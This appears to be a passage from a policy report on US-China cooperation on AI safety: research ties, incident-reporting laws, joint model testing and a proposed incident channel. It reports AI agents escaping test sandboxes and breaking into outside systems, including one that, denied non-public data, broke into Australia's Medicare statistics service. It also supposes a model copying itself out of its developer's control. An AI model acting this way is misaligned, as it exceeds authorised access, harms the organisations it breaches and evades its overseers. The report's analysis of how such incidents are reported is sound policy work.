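The figures for safety research are older or narrower. Bucknall and colleagues show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers and kept that position, but their complete data end in 2022. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. In research on bias in AI, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 13 joint American and Chinese papers and 29 joint American and British ones. The 13 joint papers with China are about 3% of the 389 papers with American authors, close to the share at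 NeurIPS. Bias is only one part of safety, and Chinese researchers have been less active in it. A count of joint papers on loss of control or cyberattacks would be more useful than either figure.

Internet barriers are unlikely to be the main reason the two countries are drifting apart. Gallo and colleagues date the start of this divergence to the 2000s, before Google left China and some two decades before the first geoblock on a chatbot. The more recent pressures are mostly legal and political. American scientists told The Wire China about visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. Some now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

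A dispute over NeurIPS in March 2026 shows that a rule can easily disrupt the sharing of research without affecting the network. On 23 March the organizers published a handbook with a link to a US Treasury search tool that lists sanctioned organizations, which seemed to bar Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime from publishing. The rule was meant to cover only a much shorter list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. On 27 March the organizers apologized and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). That same day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, stopped funding scholars to attend and said it would no longer recognize papers accepted there, according to its *Statement* (2026). It kept this policy after the apology. One Chinese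 scientist said many colleagues had decided not to submit papers, for fear of appearing "politically incorrect".

Losing joint work makes any future block more harmful, because foreign colleagues helped protect Chinese economists and inventors when they lost access to Google. Other countries can partly make up for this loss. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had grown closer to both the United States and China, whereas Britain and Germany had moved towards the United States and away from China. An idea from Shanghai can still reach California through Toronto or Paris, though perhaps more slowly.

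### Shared assessments of risk

Governments and researchers have been better at summarizing safety research together than at producing it together. The main joint summary is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list China among the more than 30 countries and organizations that nominated members of its advisory panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group.

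The United States is not on the list of nominating countries. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a commentary, says that Washington refused to back the report while Beijing supported it. American academics still helped write it, and its reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but no Chinese company. A network barrier cannot explain Washington's absence, since China took part and filters the internet far more than the United States does.

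Taking part requires little, so it is limited evidence of cooperation on harder subjects. The report summarizes existing research, so nobody has to reveal secrets, and the panel gave technical feedback without endorsing any policy. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of priorities for safety research, lists a similarly mixed group. Its contributors come from Alibaba and a research academy under China's industry ministry, as well as Western groups such as the Center for AI Safety and GovAI.

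### What researchers hold back on purpose

Some safety knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help attackers as well as defenders. Testing how dangerous a model could be requires getting the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques for doing so also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Working out how badly an AI-run cyberattack could damage a power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid, which few governments would share with a rival.

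Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any joint project could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology such as weapons, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They apply these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main worry | What reduces the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Open development, with rewards for finding flaws |
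| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend standards to suit their own companies | Avoiding subjects that touch on national security |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a joint computing cluster | A partner uses the cluster for its own ends or tampers with it | Sharing general testing software first |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | Test methods improve a rival's models, or the tests expose secrets | Starting with subjects such as false or biased answers |

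This is why they rate verification and protocols as the easier areas. A protocol, for example, mostly records what everyone already knows. Joint work could even cover the protection of model weights, because companies can agree on a security standard without showing how they have applied it, as countries have long done with encryption standards. The judgement is plausible, but it implies, awkwardly, that the knowledge safest to share is also the least useful against a particular attack. A defender needs to know which flaw the attacker will use, and an agreed protocol doesn't provide that.

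Software flaws are the clearest case. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for its Mythos model, included no Chinese organization. Chinese users still get the fixes to shared software, but the participants have little reason to look for flaws in software used mainly in China. Chinese defenders can't check that software as thoroughly until a comparable open or Chinese model is available, and by then attackers can use it too.

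Anthropic had a reason to leave them out, since a model that finds software flaws for a Chinese bank would also find them for Chinese intelligence, and the company would have had trouble telling the two uses apart. The restriction therefore protected foreign software from Chinese attackers but put Chinese defenders at some disadvantage.

Cryptography, which keeps data and messages secret, is a harder case because a weakness may have no quick fix to share. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to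 the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A weakness in an encryption method is harder to fix than a flaw in one company's software, because it affects every product that uses the method, in every country, and replacing the method can take years. Publishing the details too early would help attackers everywhere. Keeping them secret protects users in China and Europe as well as Americans, unless someone else finds the weakness, but people who don't know about it can't start replacing the method. Foreign governments have a particular reason to be uneasy about this secrecy, since part of the NSA's job is to read their communications.

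The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The evidence on the capability lag supports this. If other developers are only months behind, secrecy provides only months of protection, which help only if someone uses them to replace the weak method. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone is doing so, or how serious the weaknesses are.

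### Does safety knowledge arrive later than capabilities?

Published safety research seems to spread much faster than dangerous capabilities. A paper posted in California is available in China within hours, while open-weight models take three to ten months to match the best public closed ones. Blocking websites barely changes either delay, so by this comparison it does little to help or harm safety when research is published. But developers also have to apply the research. The strong Chinese open models of 2026 had weak safeguards against hacking requests even though the research on safeguards was public, which suggests that developers' priorities were a bigger obstacle than access to papers.

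Whether withholding knowledge gives defenders a head start depends on who they are. Organizations inside Project Glasswing got the defensive tool months before most attackers could have anything like it. Organizations outside it benefited from fixes to shared software, but otherwise they got the means of defence no sooner than attackers got the means of attack, though withholding delayed both. The situation looks worse from Beijing, because American federal agencies were among the chosen users of the later Mythos 5, and a Chinese official who regards those agencies as potential attackers would say that attackers already had the dangerous capability.

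These judgements rest on dates for a few cases, because the studies do not directly measure delays in the spread of safety knowledge. The work on Google measures how much economists, inventors and companies produced, not how long foreign ideas took to reach them. Gallo and colleagues' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Co-authorship data also miss researchers who learn from a paper without writing to its authors.

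A better measure would record when one developer first publishes a safeguard and when a developer in another country first uses it, just as researchers already date capabilities by test scores. It would be incomplete, because developers often withhold details of their safeguards to stop people from getting around them.

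## Can incident reports and test results cross borders?

A short warning about an AI incident could cross almost any border today, because it needs no patient records or model weights and very little bandwidth. Warnings still came late in 2026. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, a close ally of the United States, that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal, and no internet filter or data law seems to have caused any of the delay. The clearest legal obstacle is a Chinese rule against giving foreigners details of unpublished software flaws. Reporting laws help less than they could, because most send reports to authorities in the place that passed the law, and those authorities rarely have to tell anyone abroad. Government institutes in several countries have tested publicly downloadable models together without much trouble, but for access to the strongest hosted models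 they depend on the developer and sometimes on the US government.

### Who must report to whom

Bengio and colleagues found that most management of AI risk is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices, including incident reporting, into law.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for such models. An incident is serious if it leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.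 Signatories have two days if the model has disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. How far the duty to report extends is still unclear. Hennis argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that the Act may not have required one report that OpenAI filed. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the Act leaves some doubt about how severe an incident must be to require a report.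 In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The law scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks that OpenAI had to report this break-in but that future incidents may escape the duty (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is when most of the known incidents of 2026 happened. The AI Office still asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their summer incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the Act's enforcement.

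California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. Catastrophic harm also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such harm materially more likely. The theft of medical records by an AI agent probably wouldn't count if nobody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

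China relies mainly on its general cybersecurity rules for AI incident reporting. Since November 2025, organizations that run networks in China have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI was involved. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other organizations have four. These rules seem to be written for victims, so a Chinese developer whose agent attacked somebody else's network might not have to report it.

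The OECD published a voluntary common framework for describing AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable models | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
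| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Police, sector regulators or the cyberspace administration | 1 to 4 hours |
| OECD framework | Anyone, voluntarily | No particular authority | None |

None of these rules requires an authority to warn a government outside its own territory. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. California may forward reports to the federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments. The closest thing to a duty is in the EU's separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires a national authority to tell other affected member states about a significant incident, but not countries outside the EU.

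Incident reports cross borders mainly because one company answers to several authorities. An American developer that sells its models in Europe may have to report an incident in Texas to EU regulators. A country without a reporting law, or without a market large enough to make companies obey one, has to rely on goodwill.

Other dangerous fields have gone further. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report disease warnings within a fixed time, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which provides a shared vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. Copying them would be harder for AI because its incidents are harder to define. Mengesha's example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. Officials could argue for days about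 whether that was an emergency. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September still has no public threshold for what counts as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

### An agent in a hospital's server

Suppose a developer in one country is testing an AI agent on hacking exercises. The test environment is connected to the internet by mistake, and the agent breaks into a hospital's server in another country. The hospital needs to know which machine the agent entered, how it got in, and what it took or changed. Different kinds of law could restrict sharing different parts of this information.

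| Content of the warning | What could restrict it | Exceptions and ways round |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the attack and the address of the hospital's machine | Very little | None needed |
| Logs of what the agent did | Privacy law, if they contain personal data; company secrecy | Removing names; allowances in the GDPR for network security and for occasional transfers in the public interest |
| Patient records that the agent copied | Privacy and health data laws; limits on sending data abroad | Leaving them out; China's exemption for emergencies that threaten life or health |
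| Details of the model | Trade secrets; export controls on AI technology | Giving only the model's name and a description of its tools |
| The software flaw that the agent used | China's ban on giving foreigners details of unpublished flaws; export controls on hacking tools | Telling the software's maker; exemptions in Western controls for reporting flaws and responding to incidents |

Data laws matter less here than they might seem to, because they are meant to keep data in the country, and the warning would give the hospital information about its own patients and machines. If the developer included copied records, it would be returning them to the hospital.

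The laws are more of an obstacle afterwards, when the hospital wants to send its server logs to the developer so that engineers can work out what the agent did. A German hospital could send them fairly easily to an American company that had joined the EU's transfer framework. Sending them to a company in China would require contract clauses and an assessment of Chinese law, and the hospital's lawyers would probably advise against it. An American hospital would have to consider the Justice Department's rule on bulk health data.

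A Chinese developer would also be safer writing to the hospital than to the German police, because China bans handing stored data to foreign police without approval. If the agent had used an unpublished flaw, the developer could tell the software's maker but not the hospital, which would have to wait for the fix.

A useful warning can leave out nearly everything in the table. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email from OpenAI to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through a public interface, without a password. It listed what the model had read, mentioned a small test file the model had created, and offered a briefing with evidence, all without including any personal data.

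Many break-ins don't involve a software flaw in the legal sense. Claude models got into outside organizations mainly through weak passwords and entry points that required no login, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each of these is a single organization's mistake, so even the Chinese rule would probably not apply to a warning about it.

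Liability may deter companies from sending such a warning more than data law does. A company that sends one admits to having entered somebody else's computer without permission, and The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that the cases raised questions about who is liable and what companies must disclose. The hospital cannot be relied on to report the intrusion itself. European hospitals must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, but the organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. A reporting duty on victims does not help in such a case, so the duty should fall on the developer, which has the record of what its agent did.

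### China's 48-hour rule

The closest precedent for a law that routes warnings through a government is China's 2021 rules on software flaws. Three government bodies issued the rules in July, and they took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker.

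A case later that year showed how the rules worked. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a great many programs worldwide, and on 24 November responsibly reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Apache published a fix in December. But the ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had not reported the flaw to it promptly, and suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Other Chinese companies could conclude that telling foreigners first is risky.

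In 2023, Atlantic Council researchers traced how flaws reported to the ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft had suggested the year before that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the rule. Microsoft inferred this from the timing and did not show that any particular flaw had gone from a company's report into an attack.

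The effect on reports to foreign companies is harder to isolate. The obvious measure is how many flaws companies such as Microsoft and Apple credit to Chinese researchers in their security bulletins, and the Atlantic Council has used such credits to show how much foreign companies depend on Chinese research. But a fall in credits after 2021 could have other causes. China had discouraged its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests since 2018, and in 2020 the United States put Qihoo 360, whose staff had reported many flaws, on its export blacklist. Researchers can also ask for anonymity. A steady count would not be reassuring either. The rule lets researchers tell the maker, but the Chinese state may now learn of the flaw at about the same time, before a fix exists, and credits don't measure that.

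This applies only partly to AI incidents. An unpublished flaw is valuable to an intelligence agency, but news that an AI agent once entered a hospital's server is much less valuable unless the way in is still open. In an AI rule, the 48-hour deadline would do little harm, but a ban on telling foreigners would do damage, as would foreigners' suspicion that the state was keeping the useful information for itself. Foreigners suspect the United States of this too. It does not require companies to hand over flaws, but its agencies keep some secret, and WannaCry spread using a tool they had lost.

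### How long the warnings of 2026 took

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's working systems. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in itself and that OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. OpenAI's statement of 21 July led a competitor to check its own records, an effect that no reporting law had provided for.

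Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on Thursday 23 July and stopped all of them that day. By Friday it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the three affected organizations on Monday and had reached two of them when it published an account on 30 July. In the most serious case, the agent took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

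Three days from discovery to warning is quick, but the earliest of these incidents happened in April. Nobody had noticed because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, both believed the machines were cut off from the internet. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The original search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found while collecting material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It has not named the organizations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these warnings crossed a border.

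In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models appeared to believe that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this description after concluding that the models had been biased towards reading the evidence that way. It said its preliminary analysis had suffered because it wanted to disclose quickly. The mistake did not hurt the affected organizations, because they needed to know how the agent had got in, and the early account was good enough for that.

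OpenAI made the opposite choice in Australia. On 19 June, an internal agent that it had asked to research medical spending failed to access non-public data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November give a fairly exact timeline of what followed.

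| What was happening | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI investigated before telling Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The email sat unread in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 |
| Services Australia checked the report, then told the rest of the government | 11 to 19 September | 7.5 |

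About nine tenths of the 92 days passed before OpenAI sent the email. The company found the break-in only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review its past training and evaluation runs. It told Australians that it had waited in August because it wanted to give their government a full account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email reached Australia without difficulty, but nobody at Services Australia saw it until the next daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after it arrived.

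A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If the agent had entered a European agency's server, and if the AI Act applied to internal tests, the code of practice would have given OpenAI five days to report the break-in after learning of it, instead of the 29 it took. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the break-in. OpenAI says its current systems would have alerted staff to the activity immediately.

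Incident reports can be slow even when they stay within one government, as in Australia. ANAO, the national audit office, counted 6,042 privacy incidents at Services Australia over three years. The agency reported 165 serious data breaches to Australia's privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025, and it took 50 days or more to report 117 of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

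Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologized within a week and, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), promised to help work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. The agents had also got into systems at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department, and on 2 October the company disclosed a break-in at a further agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

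OpenAI decided it did not have to disclose the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare, because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may be right, but it means the company that ran the agent also decided whether its activity counted as an incident. Information Age reports that the affair has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

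A better contact would also have helped. Mengesha predicted that in a crisis the important conversations would be happening for the first time, or without either side knowing how the other reasons, and proposed a register where companies and governments record in advance how they would respond to given scenarios. An entry naming the person to call in Canberra would have saved up to nine days. Saving the 29 days that OpenAI spent investigating would also have required the company to commit to sending a first message before it understood everything.

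These cases are good evidence that warnings can be slow without any barrier, but they are little help in estimating how much delay a barrier would add, because no known case from 2026 required an American company to warn a Chinese organization or the reverse. An email from an American company to a hospital in Wuhan would probably arrive, but it is much less certain that the company would send one or that the hospital would dare to reply with its logs.

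### Joint tests between countries

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

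China has never been a member of the network. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group, lists the network and its joint testing among American contributions but proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. It also argues, as Beijing usually does, that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less able and willing to cooperate. But one of the report's co-leaders was from the University of Cambridge, and several Western universities had contributors, so Chinese and Western specialists can write about joint institutions even though their governments don't have one.

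The network has run three publicly known rounds of joint tests. The first, a pilot for the launch in 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when given a text to work from. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results, which would matter for any treaty based on such tests. In early 2025 they tested one model from the French company Mistral and one from Google in ten languages, including Mandarin and Farsi, though neither China nor Iran took part. The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI systems used to grade answers. The third round, in mid-2025, tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

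Data rules were unlikely to interfere with the first two rounds of testing. All three models had downloadable weights, so each institute could run them on its own machines, and the questions were prepared test material, not records about real people. Using downloadable models also avoided the problem of access, but it meant that the tests did not cover the strongest hosted models.

An institute needs the developer's permission to test those models. The American and British institutes got it in late 2024, when they jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 access became less dependable even among allies, as the June order and the British institute's missed test of Mythos 5.1 showed. Neither setback involved data protection or a rival of the United States.

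Testing a dangerous model can itself cause an incident, which makes trust harder. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in environments built by one outside partner, and the British institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. Developers run these tests with the usual hacking safeguards switched off, and each additional institute that hosts them adds another place where someone may leave a connection open. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models in such tests. A developer could reasonably apply the same requirements to a foreign government, but it could also use them as an excuse to refuse access.

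Access is also uneven between the two leading countries. American and British testers could examine Moonshot's Kimi K3 in detail without Beijing's agreement because they could download its weights. A Chinese institute that wants to check an American company's published results on Mythos has no lawful way to run the model, so it must take those results on trust.

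## Can rival governments coordinate while their networks grow apart?

The United States and China agreed on more about AI in 2026 than in any earlier year, even as the barriers between their AI industries rose. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up an incident channel. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, their leaders agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, such agreements need almost no shared network. But the two governments have not said who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what either side must do after a warning. Barriers would matter more if governments wanted to limit AI development, because each would have to check what the other was doing.

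### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

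MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the Americans, and attributes the channel's collapse after Trump returned to office mainly to its reliance on generalist diplomats and security staff. Both accounts agree that the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese delegation, rather than the one that handles arms control, so Beijing probably saw the meeting as a way to steady the relationship as much as a discussion of AI.

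In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already thought the policy was sensible.

The talks then lapsed until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find unknown software flaws. Trump visited Beijing in May, and on 19 May a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put up guardrails while competing, though he wanted some. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would agree on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state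 actors", such as criminal and terrorist groups.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing called the accusation groundless, but the talks went ahead, and when Xi visited Washington later that week the two governments agreed to the dialogue and the channel.

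The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words, except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it AI throughout. The different names would complicate any dispute over whether an ordinary chatbot's failure was an "SI incident". China's Foreign Ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

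Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

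The next day Bessent announced something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would seem to cover a missile defence system that fires by itself, but the second would not. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions no military understanding. Only Washington formally announced this result, whereas only Beijing had done so after the May summit.

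*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Barriers and talks both increased throughout the year. The American order against foreign use of Mythos came a month after the Beijing summit, and Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. One likely reason is that Mythos alarmed officials, who responded both by restricting access to it and by talking to the other country that might soon build a similar model. Barriers like these do not stop governments from meeting, but it is unclear from these events what the governments would have agreed to without them.

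### What an incident channel needs

Technically, a channel between rival governments only has to carry short messages, prove who sent them and keep working when other systems fail. China's Great Firewall would not be an obstacle, because the Chinese government runs it and would be one of the two users. AI makes it harder to prove who sent a message. Software can imitate an official's voice on the telephone, and an AI agent that has broken into a ministry's network might read or forge messages sent over it. The channel would therefore be safer on its own equipment, with codes the two sides had exchanged in advance.

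The remaining requirements are political. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, lists designated points of contact, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. EconoTimes found none of these in either government's public statements.

Whoever answers a message from the other government must understand it and be able to reach somebody who can act on it. The Asia Society analysis argues that neither government has an obvious person for this role. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models but cannot give orders, and the White House pushed out its new director in April after four days. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff at the Treasury, which has rarely dealt with AI. In China, the Foreign Ministry conducts the talks but lacks technical knowledge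 and the rank to direct the security services, and the country's network of AI safety bodies does not itself test models.

Washington's proposal sets the threshold for sending a message at incidents that could threaten national security. WannaCry would have qualified. The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026 might not have, since the agent reached health statistics and nothing suggests that it reached individual patients' records. Officials might stop sending messages if a low threshold required many embarrassing ones about minor events, but with a high threshold, the first message would arrive when the other side was already under attack.

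Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. To Beijing, this would look like espionage or preparation for sabotage. Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries about this kind of misreading. Washington could prevent it by telling Beijing what the agent was, what it had touched and when the company had switched it off. But Beijing would have to believe the warning, which would be easier if the two governments had agreed beforehand what evidence should follow it and how soon.

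The company would also have to tell its own government first. Lim and Kok note that the private sector is missing from the plan, although companies run the models on both sides. OpenAI took nearly three months to notice and report the Australian break-in, and a fast line between two capitals could not have carried a warning during that time. Domestic reporting duties and better monitoring would speed up such a warning more than any improvement to the line.

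Earlier lines between the two countries failed for a different reason in at least two crises, when Chinese officials did not answer. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The telephones worked both times. Beijing may have stayed silent to show its anger, or because officials had no instructions yet. Officials could stay silent after an AI incident for the same reasons.

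### The Cold War hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union shared hardly any communication links in the early 1960s. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line the following June and opened it in August.

The hotline used teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think. A cable carried the messages through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio link through Tangier served as a backup. Each government made the random key tapes that encrypted its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy, so neither had to reveal a secret cipher. The two countries built this private link even though they had almost no network in common.

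Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to help the ship, not to join the war. An AI channel would carry similar messages, in which one government explains an alarming event before the other draws its own conclusion.

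The comparison is weaker in two respects. Johnson knew where the American aircraft were going, but a government whose company has lost track of an agent may not know what the agent is doing. The Soviet Union could also watch the aircraft with its own ships and radar, whereas China could examine the computers an agent had entered but not the company's record of why the agent entered them.

The hotline itself was also set up quickly. Operators were on duty from the start, but the rules on what to report, and a duty to respond to the incident, came eight years later. The AI channel is at about the stage the hotline had reached in the summer of 1963.

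| | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China on AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Teleprinter line, 1963 | Agreed in September 2026, with no public details |
| Staff | Operators on duty from 1963, and permanent risk reduction centres from 1988 | Not announced |
| Threshold | From 1971, any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation | Not defined; Washington proposed threats to national security |
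| Response | From 1971, the weapon's owner must try at once to make it harmless | Not announced |

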